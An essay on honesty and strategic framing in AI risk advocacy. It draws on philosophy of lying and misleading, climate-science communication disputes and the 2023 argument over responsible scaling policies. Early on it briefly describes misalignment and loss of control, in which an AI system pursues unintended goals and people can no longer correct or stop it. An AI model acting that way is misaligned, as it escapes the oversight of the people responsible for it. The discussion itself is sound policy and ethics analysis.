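# Honesty and strategic framing in AI risk advocacy

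## When a true statement about AI risk can mislead

AI safety advocates are people and groups who try to persuade officials or the public to act against severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. They include think-tank staff, lobbyists, academics, essayists and protesters, and they disagree about which risks are the worst. They also disagree about whether it is acceptable for advocates to talk to politicians about the dangers politicians already fear while saying little about the one they themselves fear most.

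An adviser can be accused of deceiving a legislator even if everything she tells him is true. Suppose she thinks AI systems may one day escape human control, and fears this more than anything else AI could bring. She spends a half-hour meeting with him discussing terrorists who might use a chatbot to help them make a pathogen, and China's military use of AI. He leaves believing that terrorists and China worry her most.

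The danger she left out begins with misalignment, when an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Developers train modern systems on examples and feedback instead of writing their aims into the code, so a system can learn a goal that looks right during training but later turns out to differ from the intended one. Loss of control, which some writers call "takeover", is when people can no longer correct or stop such a system. It can happen without anyone wanting it, which makes it hard to explain to a politician in half an hour.

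Misuse is harm people cause by deliberately using AI for bad ends, such as cyberattacks. The system does what its user wants, and the bad intentions are the user's. Police and intelligence services already know how to deal with such people, at least in principle.

Framing means choosing which aspects of an issue to stress, and a speaker can do it without saying anything false. National security framing presents AI risk mainly as a matter of hostile states, weapons and attacks. It can include loss of control, since a system that nobody can shut down is also a security problem, but a speaker can use the framing for years without mentioning loss of control. An advocate's private ranking is how she actually ranks these risks. Her public statements also suggest a ranking, and the complaint against the adviser is that the two do not match.

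### Lying, misleading and withholding

James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) sets out the traditional definition, in which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it false, and intends that person to believe it true. The statement need not be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner who wants to protect a comrade tells his interrogators that the man is hiding in the cemetery, thinking he is somewhere else. The comrade happens to be there, and the guards catch him. The prisoner still lied, though what he said was true. By the same reasoning, an adviser who says "loss of control doesn't worry me" while it terrifies her is lying, even if there turns out to be nothing to fear. The adviser in the half-hour briefing believed every sentence she said, so by this definition she did not lie.

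Some writers define lying more broadly. Sissela Bok counted as a lie any intentionally deceptive message that someone states, and Paul Ekman also counted deliberate concealment without a statement. In 2023, some critics said that hiding a belief about AI is itself a lie, a claim that requires a definition like Ekman's.

In *Lying, Misleading, and Negligent Falsehood*, addressed to statisticians, the philosopher of language Jennifer Saul (2021) gives a rough account of deliberate misleading as using a true statement to lead the audience into a false belief. Her example is her own CV. "I'm an expert on statistics" would be a lie, while "I've appeared on a United Nations Statistical Commission Panel" would be true but leave people believing much the same thing. Philosophers also call this paltering. A standard example is Bill Clinton's "There is no improper relationship," which was strictly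 true if his affair with Monica Lewinsky was over by the time he said it. A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but misleading someone requires success, so a charge of misleading always involves a claim about what the listener came to think.

*Logic and Conversation* (Grice 1975) gives the usual account of how a true sentence can plant a false belief. People in a conversation assume that the speaker is cooperating, which includes being relevant and saying as much as the purpose requires. When the words alone fall short of that, listeners infer whatever further meaning would make the speaker cooperative. In Grice's example, a letter of reference for a pupil applying for a philosophy job praises only his English and his regular attendance at tutorials. The writer knows the pupil well and knows the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the pupil is no good at philosophy. Grice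 calls a meaning conveyed this way an implicature.

The letter-writer wants the reader to notice what was left out, while the adviser hopes the legislator won't. Grice distinguished the two cases, noting that a speaker who breaks a conversational rule "quietly and unostentatiously" will in some cases be liable to mislead. He also described an honest alternative, opting out, in which the speaker makes it plain that she is not going to say everything. An adviser opts out if she begins, "I've come to talk about bioweapons, and they aren't my biggest worry about AI." This takes one sentence, but it will probably prompt a follow-up question she would rather avoid.

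What her answer implies also depends on the question. If the legislator had asked what about AI should worry him most, an answer about bioweapons would imply that she ranks them above other AI risks. The same answer would imply nothing about her other fears if he had asked how AI might help someone build a bioweapon.

Withholding means not mentioning something. On the traditional definition there are no lies of omission, since a lie needs a statement, but philosophers disagree about whether withholding can deceive. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that stopping someone from acquiring a true belief is a form of deception, as when one hides part of the newspaper to keep a friend from reading about an earthquake abroad. Mahon replies that this only leaves her ignorant. Not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. The most useful test for the briefing comes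 from the philosopher Joseph Ellin, whom *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying* quotes as saying that withholding is deception when it leads the uninformed person to a false conclusion. A legislator who has no idea what the adviser ranks first merely lacks a fact. If he now thinks she ranks bioweapons first, he has acquired a false belief, and her silence could cause that only if he expected her to speak up.

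A related practice, second-best advocacy, is arguing for a policy one thinks achievable while preferring a stronger one. An advocate does this if she campaigns for a reporting requirement but would like a halt to the most advanced AI development. She says nothing false as long as she claims only that the requirement would help. Thomas Carson's work on bargaining gives her a little more defense. He argues that a speaker lies only when she guarantees the truth of what she says, and that two hardened negotiators who both routinely misstate their limits offer each other no such guarantee when they say "that is the highest I can go". A legislator who hears every request as an opening bid will not assume that the advocate's bill is all she wants, but one who takes her for a neutral expert may well assume it is. If she tells the latter that the bill would be enough, believing that it would not,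 she has lied to him.

### Is misleading any better than lying?

Suppose the adviser did mislead the legislator. Many people feel she behaved better than if she had lied to him, and most philosophers used to agree. Jonathan Webber (2023) sets out three positions on whether that is right. Saul finds no moral difference between lying and misleading as such, Clea Rees thinks misleading is generally worse, and Webber thinks lying is.

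Saul argues that a liar and a misleader can have the same intention and produce the same result, and that their methods are close, since both rely on the ordinary rules of conversation to create a false belief. The stock reply, which goes back to Kant, is that the misled listener drew the inference himself and so is partly responsible. *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Saul's 2012 book of that name, recounts her answer. Someone who is mugged while walking through a dangerous district with a full wallet showing did more to bring it about than someone mugged on a safe street, but the mugger is no less guilty. The reviewer is not quite satisfied, because a mugging victim need do nothing at all, whereas a misled person has to form the belief. That objection carries less weight in a briefing than it might in casual conversation, because a legislator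 who cannot check the subject himself has to presume that his adviser is cooperating if he is to get any use out of her advice.

Saul concluded from this, in *Just go ahead and lie*, that, outside some very special contexts, a person who feels she has to deceive might as well lie. Her exceptions include courtroom testimony and political interviews, and an expert briefing a lawmaker is similar to both.

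Rees judges misleading more harshly because it abuses more of the hearer's trust. Hearers have to trust both what a speaker asserts and what she implies. Lying abuses the first kind of trust, and misleading abuses both.

*Liar!* (Webber 2013) compares lying and misleading by how much credibility a speaker loses when she is caught. Someone caught misleading loses credibility in what she implies, but others can still believe what she flatly asserts, whereas a known liar loses credibility in both. Webber's example is a British television interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked the former Home Secretary Michael Howard the same yes-or-no question twelve times in two minutes. Howard never answered yes or no. He looked evasive, but his stubborn refusal to say something false arguably made his plain assertions more believable than before. On this view, a legislator who discovers the adviser's omission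 can keep relying on her if he learns to ask direct questions, such as whether bioweapons are what worries her most. But this only works if he knows there is something to ask about, and he has no reason to suspect that after half an hour on pathogens.

Surveys of ordinary judgement give Webber little support. *Is lying morally different from misleading?* reports an experiment in which 761 participants considered ten matched pairs of deceptions, one a lie and the other merely misleading. They judged the two about equally bad and expected roughly the same damage to future trust. Webber's claim is about how society has reason to respond, so survey answers cannot refute it. But an advocate concerned about her reputation should probably pay more attention to the survey, because it may help her very little to point out that she never said anything false.

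Another way to defend the moral distinction between lying and misleading is to find a wrong that only liars commit. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Sam Berstler describes a woman called Judith who finds her brother's cake disgusting but tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. This is true, because her only other dessert that week was a burned experiment. Berstler thinks Judith probably did wrong but was not unfair to anybody. Berstler argues that language works because speakers mostly keep to a convention of truthfulness, and that a liar benefits from this convention without doing her share to maintain it, whereas Judith kept to it. Viebahn, replying in *Ethics*, doubts that this fits people's intuitions, and argues that some lies lack the unfairness Berstler describes and that fairness is not the only morally relevant difference.

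In *The Lying-Misleading Distinction* (2021), Emanuel Viebahn argues that a liar takes on a commitment that a misleader avoids. In one example, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health yesterday but knows that he has since been killed. If the doctor says "He's fine", she commits herself to a falsehood. If she says that she saw him yesterday and he was fine, she does not, and she can consistently deny a colleague's accusation that she lied. Viebahn adds in a footnote that she could not consistently deny having tried to deceive the woman. The AI adviser is in the same position. She can rebut "you lied to me", but if she meant the legislator to believe that bioweapons were her chief fear, she cannot rebut "you tried to make me believe something you knew was false".

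Leth (2022), in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, goes further and argues that the division of responsibility behind the distinction between lying and misleading is unstable. In practice, Leth says, nobody can hold speakers responsible for their utterances without also holding them responsible for what hearers take them to convey. That seems right for advice, because the hearer acts on the overall impression and seldom remembers the individual sentences.

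A rule against literal falsehood can even harm the person who follows it. *Firming Up Not-Lying Around Its Edge-Cases Is Less Broadly Useful* (Davis 2019) takes up a scene from Ayn Rand's novel *Atlas Shrugged* in which a state science institute wants to discredit a superior new alloy. Zack Davis imagines the young scientist who has to draft the statement, checking each sentence for truth as he types it. He writes that a sudden fissure *may* appear after heavy use, which is true. The finished statement contains no lies but is thoroughly deceptive. Davis notes that a reader who knew how corrupt the institute was could infer that the metal must be excellent, since the institute found nothing worse to say about it. The public won't make that inference because it trusts the institute.

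### The briefing in numbers

What a listener infers from a true statement depends heavily on what he expects. Suppose that before the meeting, the legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that the adviser ranks misalignment as the top risk. She then opens with bioweapons. To apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability from evidence, he needs to estimate how often advisers who rank misalignment first would open that way, and how often other advisers would.

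Suppose he assumes that advisers speak their minds. He thinks those who rank misalignment first would lead with bioweapons 10% of the time, and all others 80% of the time. Out of 1,000 such advisers, 300 rank misalignment first and 30 of them lead with bioweapons; of the remaining 700, 560 do. So among the 590 who open this way, 30 rank misalignment first:

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.03 / 0.59 ≈ 5%

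Now suppose he expects advisers to tailor their pitch, and thinks that those who rank misalignment first would lead with bioweapons 60% of the time, against 80% for the others:

(0.30 × 0.60) / (0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.80) = 0.18 / 0.74 ≈ 24%

The adviser spoke the same true sentences both times, and she does rank misalignment first. The trusting legislator's estimate of the chance that she ranks it first fell from 30% to 5%, a long way from the truth. The worldly legislator's estimate fell by six points. A complete cynic, who thinks everyone opens with bioweapons whatever they believe, would learn something about bioweapons but nothing about her priorities, and would stay at 30%.

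Every advocate who tailors her message makes sincere advocates a little harder to believe, because legislators come to expect tailoring. When an adviser who sincerely ranks bioweapons first opens with them, a legislator who expects plain speaking goes from 70% to 95% confident that misalignment is not her main concern, while one who expects tailoring goes from 70% to only 76%.

The figures are made up, but the mechanism has some experimental support. In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) modelled a listener who knows that a speaker wants to persuade, and so treats the speaker's choice of evidence as evidence too. They tested the model on 723 people with a game about five hidden sticks, each between one and nine inches long. A contestant shows the judge one stick, and everyone knows that this contestant wins if the judge decides that the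 sticks average more than five inches, while a rival wins if the judge decides they average less. Before judging, participants said which stick they thought a contestant would show. The 485 who expected the strongest stick available moved away from the contestant's claim when they saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "long". Their average belief was 34.7 on a scale where 50 is neutral. The other 238, who expected contestants to hedge, stayed at 50.1.

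So people do draw conclusions from what a persuader leaves out, and those conclusions vary with what they expected of her. Judging a persuader was easier in the game than it is in politics, because the rules told everyone what each contestant wanted. A legislator often has to guess whether he is listening to a campaigner or a disinterested expert.

### What to ask of a real case

Some advocates sincerely rank misuse or state rivalry first. They may think that malicious people are a certainty and misaligned machines a conjecture, or that an authoritarian state with a lead in AI is a worse prospect than either. An adviser with those views could give the very same briefing, word for word, without misleading anybody. No transcript can tell her apart from the adviser who is hiding something. Four questions help to sort real cases:

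1. What did the advocate say?
2. What did the advocate leave out?
3. What could that audience fairly expect to hear?
4. Does evidence document the advocate's private ranking, or do critics only allege it?

Judging whether a statement misleads starts with its exact words, because a single flat denial ("we aren't worried about that") can turn a question of framing into one of lying. An omission matters if the missing item bears on what the audience had to decide. A briefing on laboratory security can leave out loss of control of AI without misleading anyone, but a briefing on which AI law to pass probably cannot.

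How much people expect a speaker to volunteer depends on her role, who pays her, and what the listener asked. They don't expect a lobbyist to make the case against her own bill. They expect a good deal more of scientists, though climate and health researchers have argued over how much. An advocate who both lobbies and presents herself as a scientist can expect people to hold her to the scientist's standard in both roles.

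Critics most often skip the fourth question. Good evidence of how an advocate privately ranks risks would be her own words in an interview, a leaked email or an old essay, or an admission that she plays down one risk because audiences respond better to another. Her friends' opinions and her funder's interests are much weaker evidence, since people in the same movement disagree and organisations give money for several reasons at once. An essay from 2021 shows what she thought then, and she may have changed her mind since.

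## Candour and persuasion in climate and health science

Climate scientists were arguing about candour and persuasion decades before AI safety advocates were, and much of their argument goes back to one magazine interview. In October 1989 the climatologist Stephen Schneider told *Discover* that scientists who speak in public have two conflicting duties. As scientists they promise to tell the whole truth, with "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". As human beings they want a better world, which here meant reducing the risk of disastrous climate change. That requires broad public support, and therefore media coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," Schneider said, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist would have to find the right balance between being effective and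 being honest, he said, adding, "I hope that means being both."

Schneider's critics usually quoted only part of his remark. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon used it in *APS News*, the newspaper of the American Physical Society. In *Resources and Population*, Simon argued that almost every measure of human welfare was improving and complained that some forecasters knowingly exaggerated, giving Schneider as his example. The quotation he printed began by suggesting that scientists should consider "stretching the truth" to win support, which Schneider had never said. It left out the sentences about the duty to tell the whole truth, the phrase "double ethical bind" and the closing hope of being both effective and honest.

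After the issue went to press, Simon told the editor that the line about stretching the truth was wrong. The paper gave Schneider space to reply, and he printed the whole passage with Simon's selections marked. He objected that even the corrected quotation misrepresented him, and said he had explained the context to Simon in person months before, when the two debated on Australian television. Although the corrected quotation used only Schneider's own words, readers could still conclude that he favoured exaggerating, because it omitted the sentences that would have prevented that reading.

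Schneider said that he had been complaining about sound bites, because nobody on the news gets enough time to cover every caveat or every plausible threat. He recommended using metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and keeping a graded set of writings, from editorials to articles to books, so that anyone who hears the short version can look up the doubts. He urged scientists to tell audiences that "what can happen" and "what are the odds" are scientific questions while "what to do" is a value choice, and to say which of their probabilities are objective and which are subjective.

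Schneider's 1996 reply is right about the misquotation but a little generous to his original remark. In 1989, being effective meant winning public support with scary scenarios. In 1996 he said it meant presenting all the plausible threats, a much more innocent aim. The full *Discover* passage does not recommend exaggeration, but it does not rule out keeping quiet about doubts either. His remedies are more useful than the remark. An adviser who followed them could spend her half-hour on bioweapons as long as she had published her ranking of the other dangers somewhere, and a legislator's aide could find it in ten minutes. But this only helps if someone looks. Schneider had books in print that set out his caveats, and people still quoted the half-sentence.

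### Open and hidden advocates

Schneider left the balance to each scientist's conscience. Roger Pielke Jr, then at the University of Colorado, focused more on which role the scientist was playing and whether everyone could see it. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, a chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, Pielke (2007) uses four idealised roles. The pure scientist stays out of politics. The science arbiter answers factual questions for a decision-maker, as an expert committee does. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single option. The honest broker tries to clarify or widen it, as a travel website lists the available flights without telling anyone where to go.

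Pielke thinks advocates have "a noble role in any democracy", but he objects to the stealth issue advocate, who campaigns while claiming to be a pure scientist or an arbiter. In a later post under the same title, he says such people hide their advocacy "behind a façade of science", and he thinks nothing politicises science faster. He is wary of experts who call themselves "science communicators" without deciding which role they are in. He also doubts that any one person can be an arbiter or an honest broker on a heated subject, since everyone has biases and almost nobody knows everything relevant. He would give both jobs to committees, though committees can fail too. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?*, a review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke accuses the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses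 climate research, of stealth advocacy.

Pielke sorts experts by how they affect the range of choices and whether they admit it. An AI safety advocate who tells a committee "I'm here because I want this bill" easily passes this test. She fails if she introduces herself as a technical expert who has come only to explain the facts, then picks the facts that favour the bill. The adviser in the half-hour briefing is a harder case. Suppose the legislator knows what she is campaigning for but is wrong about why she wants it. By Pielke's criteria, she still belongs in the respectable category because she is open about her goal, even though she is quiet about her reasons.

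### The case for framing

In *Framing Science*, published in the journal *Science* in April 2007 and reprinted in full by Bownds (2007), communication researcher Matthew Nisbet and journalist Chris Mooney argued that scientists were too attached to technical detail. They wrote that most people are not informed or motivated enough to weigh competing arguments, and filter what they hear through their political or religious values. A Pew survey that January had found that 23% of college-educated Republicans attributed global warming to human activity, compared with 75% of Democrats. Republican leaders had been stressing scientific uncertainty and the economic burden of action. Environmentalists had responded by emphasizing catastrophe and polar bears on shrinking ice, which drew accusations of alarmism.

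Nisbet and Mooney wanted scientists to stress whatever aspect of an issue matters to their audience, without misrepresenting the science. Evangelical leaders had started to present climate change as a question of religious morality, and the business pages as an opportunity to sell new technology. Defenders of evolution could talk about medical advances, or about the tax dollars that school-board battles waste. In many cases, they concluded, scientists should "strategically avoid emphasizing the technical details of science when trying to defend it".

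Earle Holland, who ran research communications at Ohio State University, wrote to *Science* to call this misleading. In a reply carried by Big Think, Nisbet and Mooney pointed out that scientists already frame things, stressing some details over others whenever they write a grant proposal, draft a paper or give expert testimony. That is true, but it is a weak defence, because a committee listening to testimony may not expect a sales pitch as a grant reviewer does.

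Their examples are more persuasive than their argument. A book by the biologist E. O. Wilson presented conservation to religious readers as a personal and moral duty. A documentary narrated by Keanu Reeves and Alanis Morissette featured climate experts alongside religious leaders, and churches and synagogues hosted forums about it. Both works left little doubt about what worried their makers, and they gave religious audiences an additional reason to care about what alarmed the scientists.

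Other critics asked what framing was supposed to serve. PZ Myers, a biologist and blogger, asked on Freethought Blogs (2007) why someone who advocated strangling puppies could not use the same technique to put his hobby in a positive frame. Zimmer (2007), in *Scientists Armed With Frames*, wrote that scientists must frame, "but for what?" He agreed with Nisbet and Mooney "only up to a point" and found the idea murky.

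Under Nisbet and Mooney's rule, a campaigning expert may lead with bioweapons if that persuades a legislator, provided that what she tells him about bioweapons is accurate. He could still come away with false beliefs about her, for example about which risk worries her most.

### Leaving out the part nobody can model

Experts can give people the wrong idea by omission even when they aren't campaigning for anything. The IPCC's 2007 assessment had to estimate future sea-level rise from three processes: seawater expands as it warms, mountain glaciers melt, and the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica lose ice, partly by sliding into the ocean. *An example of the importance of communicating uncertainty in a science-policy interface*, a case study from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, explains that scientists had no models that could estimate future changes in the sliding,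 and that the working group on physical science treated the ice sheets differently from the other two processes. The result was confusing and the published projections were incomplete, so some readers may have underestimated the danger.

Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer took this as their test case in *The ethics of scientific communication under uncertainty* (2014). They wanted scientists to make such decisions on principle instead of case by case. They named five principles: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, transparency about process, and stating how uncertain the conclusions are. Some of these, above all honesty, matter in themselves, while others are only means to an end, and scientists may trade those off against each other.

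This seems to give a campaigning expert a fair amount of latitude. She can give up some precision to make a short briefing relevant to a busy legislator. It would be much harder to justify a list of AI's dangers that omits loss of control without saying so. Such a list resembles a sea-level projection that leaves out ice sliding into the sea, because in both cases the missing item is the hardest to estimate and may be the largest. The honest course is to say that the list is incomplete and roughly why.

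The climate scientist James Hansen thought that his colleagues' caution had become a problem. In *Scientific reticence and sea level rise*, he suggested that reticence, which serves scientists well in research, can keep the public from hearing about real dangers. "We may rue reticence, if it serves to lock in future disasters," he wrote. Unlike Schneider's critics, who worried that scientists would say too much to get attention, Hansen worried that they would hold back to protect their standing with each other.

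### Do experts owe the public sincerity?

These writers mostly assume that scientists should be honest, and disagree about what honesty requires. But in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), the philosopher Stephen John argues that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent, and that the usual claims that they do are dangerous.

Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, sets out John's account of how laypeople learn from bodies like the IPCC before criticising it. On this account, a layperson must accept two things: first, that the institution works properly, so that the best explanation of why its scientists assert something is that the claim met scientific standards; and second, that she ought to accept claims that meet those standards. People who reject climate science usually grant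 the second and deny the first, because they think politics or money explains what the scientists say. Astrologers, by contrast, may follow their own standards faithfully, but most people see no reason to accept those standards.

John argues against sincerity on the grounds that neither step depends on what the speaker privately thinks. A spokesman may properly announce his institution's consensus even if he personally doubts it, and a scientist should not publicly assert a belief based on unreviewed evidence, however sincerely he holds it.

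The case against openness rests on the public's naive picture of how science works. In 2009, just before a major climate summit, somebody made public emails between prominent climate scientists. In one, a scientist described using a colleague's "trick" to "hide the decline" in a data series. The director of the research unit at the centre of the affair admitted that the emails "do not read well", but on closer inspection they showed nothing like fraud. Outsiders were comparing ordinary talk between scientists with an idealised image of science, and some lost trust in scientists who deserved it.

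John points out that officials may take honesty about uncertainty as a sign of incompetence or an excuse to do nothing. He concedes that honesty should be the default, but thinks an institution may sometimes give a figure more precise than the evidence allows if that brings people to a belief they have good reason to hold. He calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading. He rejects "wishful speaking", which seems to mean asserting things because one would like them accepted, whether or not they meet scientific standards.

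Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, recalls a 1961 survey in which about 90% of doctors said they would choose not to tell patients that they had cancer. Some feared, without evidence, that the patients would kill themselves. Moore sees two practical problems with well-leading. Experts cannot do it openly, because it stops working once the audience knows. It also works only on people who already trust the expert, and it tends to damage the expert's credibility with suspicious people, of whom climate scientists faced many in 2009.

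Moore also thinks John forgets that laypeople seldom judge experts alone. They rely on proxies such as elected representatives, journalists and campaign groups. During the AIDS epidemic, ACT-UP activists learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them, and many people outside the laboratory relied on the activists' judgement. After the email affair, eight separate inquiries made checks that ordinary citizens could not. Figdor adds that listeners choose between competing sources, so John needs a third step in which they rank scientific institutions above the rest. Someone who trusts a television channel more than the IPCC will be hard to well-lead, especially if the channel can show that the IPCC shaded a number.

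Kelsall, in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, rejects John's position too, and Impact Ethics' *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026) warns that trust starts to erode once people suspect that somebody is withholding information "for their own good". But according to *Lying increases trust in science*, openness about good news raises trust and openness about bad news lowers it, which gives an institution that wants trust an incentive to lie. Its proposed remedy is to teach people that science is fallible. These claims are compatible because disclosing bad news lowers trust immediately, while concealing it lowers trust only if somebody finds out. To use invented figures, if candour lowered trust by five points and exposure lowered it by thirty, concealment would preserve more trust on average only while the chance of exposure was below one in six.

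John's arguments about sincerity are the adviser's best defence in this debate. If she represents an institute whose agreed position is that bioweapons come first, she can present that position without mentioning that she dissents. And if her fear of loss of control rests on a hunch, perhaps she ought to keep it out of a briefing that a legislator will treat as expert advice. But this defence works only for someone who speaks on behalf of a body with real standards of evidence, and many AI safety advocates speak for themselves or for a campaign group. Well-leading does not cover her case either. John would permit a simplification that brings the legislator to a well-supported belief, but her briefing leaves him with the false belief that she ranks bioweapons first.

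### Does advocacy cost a scientist credibility?

Experts who keep their policy views quiet often say that they are protecting their credibility. In the summer of 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether climate scientists need to do this, publishing the result in 2017. They showed people a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson and one Facebook post in which he promoted a recent interview. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* gives the sample as 1,235 Americans, nationally representative and recruited online. The researchers told some people that Wilson was a climate scientist and others that he was the chief meteorologist at a local television station, and randomly assigned each person one of six posts. A co-author describes the posts in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without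 losing the public's trust?*. In some, Wilson only reported new evidence on climate change or discussed the risks and benefits of several policies. In others he called for unspecified action, lower carbon emissions from coal-fired power plants, or more nuclear power plants.

Wilson lost credibility only when he called for nuclear plants. People found him as credible when he called for action in general as when he only described the evidence, and their opinion of climate scientists as a group did not noticeably fall. Conservatives found him less credible than other people did, whether or not he advocated anything.

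"Not noticeably" leaves some room. If the six groups were equal in size, about 206 people read each post. A simple comparison between two groups that large, with the usual 5% significance test, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of

2.8 × √(2 / 206) ≈ 0.28

standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's ratings spread. It would often miss anything much smaller. So the experiment gives good reason to doubt that ordinary advocacy ruins a scientist, and rather less to think that it costs nothing.

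The posts were also mild. Participants never saw the interview, Wilson said nothing partisan, and he was an older white man who fit the common image of a scientist. The Conversation advises more caution with specific, unpopular policies. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist at the University of British Columbia, welcomed the findings in a commentary but warned colleagues against taking them as a "green light" to say anything they liked.

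Newer work has not overturned the result. van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, gave almost 1,000 Dutch people a scientist's text about making gardens greener, written in a neutral or an advocating tone. Overall, people found the scientist more credible when he advocated. This is weak evidence about contested topics, since few people strongly oppose greener gardens. Beall, Myers and colleagues, in *Controversy matters*, used more varied topics, including flu and marijuana, and examined whether a scientist's position affects credibility by changing the motives people attribute to the scientist.

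*Climate advocacy and activism by scientists* (Finnerty, Sachisthal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature and concludes that the effects of advocacy depend on who is advocating, to whom, how, and in what political context. According to Lancaster University's summary, *Insight into scientific advocacy on climate change*, the review found no consistent evidence that advocacy strengthens or undermines a scientist's credibility, public trust or support for climate action.

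### What carries over to AI

AI safety advocates often speak as experts and campaigners in the same meeting. The climate experiments suggest that they can say openly that they want a law without much loss of credibility. Calling for a halt to the most advanced AI development is probably closer to Wilson's call for nuclear plants than to the Dutch gardens example, so advocates who fear that it would damage their credibility may well be right. That explains why someone might settle for second-best advocacy.

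The experiments are less useful for judging the adviser's private ranking, because people who read Wilson's post knew what he was asking for and had no reason to think he was hiding his motive. An adviser who conceals her main fear risks being caught, and a better guide to what happens then is the survey in which people expected misleading to damage future trust about as much as lying does. A legislator also differs from most listeners. He may meet the same adviser again for years, and he is one of the proxies voters rely on to judge experts for them, so he passes on any wrong idea he gets.

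Schneider's bind involved a temptation to play up frightening scenarios and play down doubts. The adviser is instead tempted to leave out the scenario that frightens her most, because it sounds like science fiction and she wants to be invited back. Hansen's complaint about reticence fits her much better than the accusation of alarmism that critics make against AI safety advocates in general.

The largest difference between climate and AI advocacy is that the dangers of AI do not share a single remedy. Someone persuaded to care about the climate by Nisbet and Mooney's religious frame will support much the same measures as someone who read the IPCC report, since both want lower emissions. But a legislator who worries about bioweapons may vote to screen orders for synthetic DNA and restrict what chatbots say about pathogens, and then feel that he has dealt with AI. If he worries about China,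 he may want American companies to go faster, which an adviser who fears loss of control could regard as the worst outcome available. An advocate who picks a frame because legislators respond to it therefore has to check whether it leads to the policy she wants, and a legislator who does not know her real concern cannot help her do so.

John's worry about transparency applies least to AI risk advocacy. The climate emails looked worse than they were because outsiders did not know how scientists talk among themselves. An AI safety advocate's leaked private messages might also be misread because of jargon and bad jokes. But if she had written that she talks to Congress about bioweapons because nobody there takes AI takeover seriously, legislators would understand her without an expert's help.

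## The 2023 dispute over hiding support for a halt

In October 2023, two advocates, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, accused much of their own movement of lying. They ran Conjecture, a London AI company, and wanted an immediate stop to the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they complained about people who hide which policy they would choose, whereas the adviser in the half-hour briefing hid which danger she feared most.

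They had been talking about a halt with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, and wrote that too many of them reasoned like this:

1. Stopping AGI would be wonderful, but it can't be done.
2. So I'll argue for something achievable instead, though it falls short of the ideal.
3. If I sound too extreme, people will stop listening to me about the achievable thing.
4. So I'll choose my words tactically, but I won't tell any outright lies.

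The third step refers to the Overton window, the range of political positions that can get a hearing. Leahy and Alfour denied that the fourth step keeps anyone honest. They wrote that hiding a belief "in ways that predictably leads people to believe false things, is lying", whatever the speaker intends and however it feels.

Their main example was the responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company's published commitment to test its AI systems for dangerous abilities as they grow more powerful and to have specified safeguards ready before it passes each danger level. If the safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to pause until they are.

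Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the first such policy that September. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that had helped develop the idea, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Alfour thought that many safety advocates praised these policies loudly while privately believing that in a saner world all AGI development would already have stopped. They also said that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had used its policy to portray a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.

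As a result, they said, people kept telling them that they were a minority and that most of the AI safety community saw an acceptable way to carry on, and AI companies used the same argument against them. They could name only two people who consistently called for a stop in public, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They wrote that "the loudest silence" came from Paul Christiano, ARC's founder.

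Leahy and Alfour admitted that candour would reduce people's influence in the short term, but argued that someone should be honest even if she estimated that honesty raised the chance of doom. One reason was that people underestimate the side effects of tactical speech, which undercuts allies the speaker doesn't know about and makes it more acceptable for others to be evasive. They also thought the Overton window would move if enough respected people spoke openly. They imagined ARC and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy announcing that in a sane world all AGI progress would stop, with safety staff and then company leaders repeating it.

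### What the accused had published

Christiano's views were public within about a day of the accusation. He replied in the comments that he had written a post the week before at several people's request, and that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, wrote that in an ideal world it would be safest to pause at once and resume only when people were readier for the technology. He also wanted government regulation, because he did not expect voluntary promises to be universal or well supervised. He thought a very good set of policies might cut the risk tenfold, but he doubted the name, since people could reasonably object that a private company causing a 1% risk of extinction is not "responsible".

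He was not secretly campaigning for a halt, though. He thought a pause would clearly reduce risk if it were global, lasting and enforced, and also covered the manufacture of computing hardware. But he thought such a pause would be costly and politically difficult, and he expected good RSPs to deliver most of the benefit. He thought a pause on large training runs in the West alone might make things worse, because chips would keep improving and development could catch up very quickly or move to countries with laxer rules.

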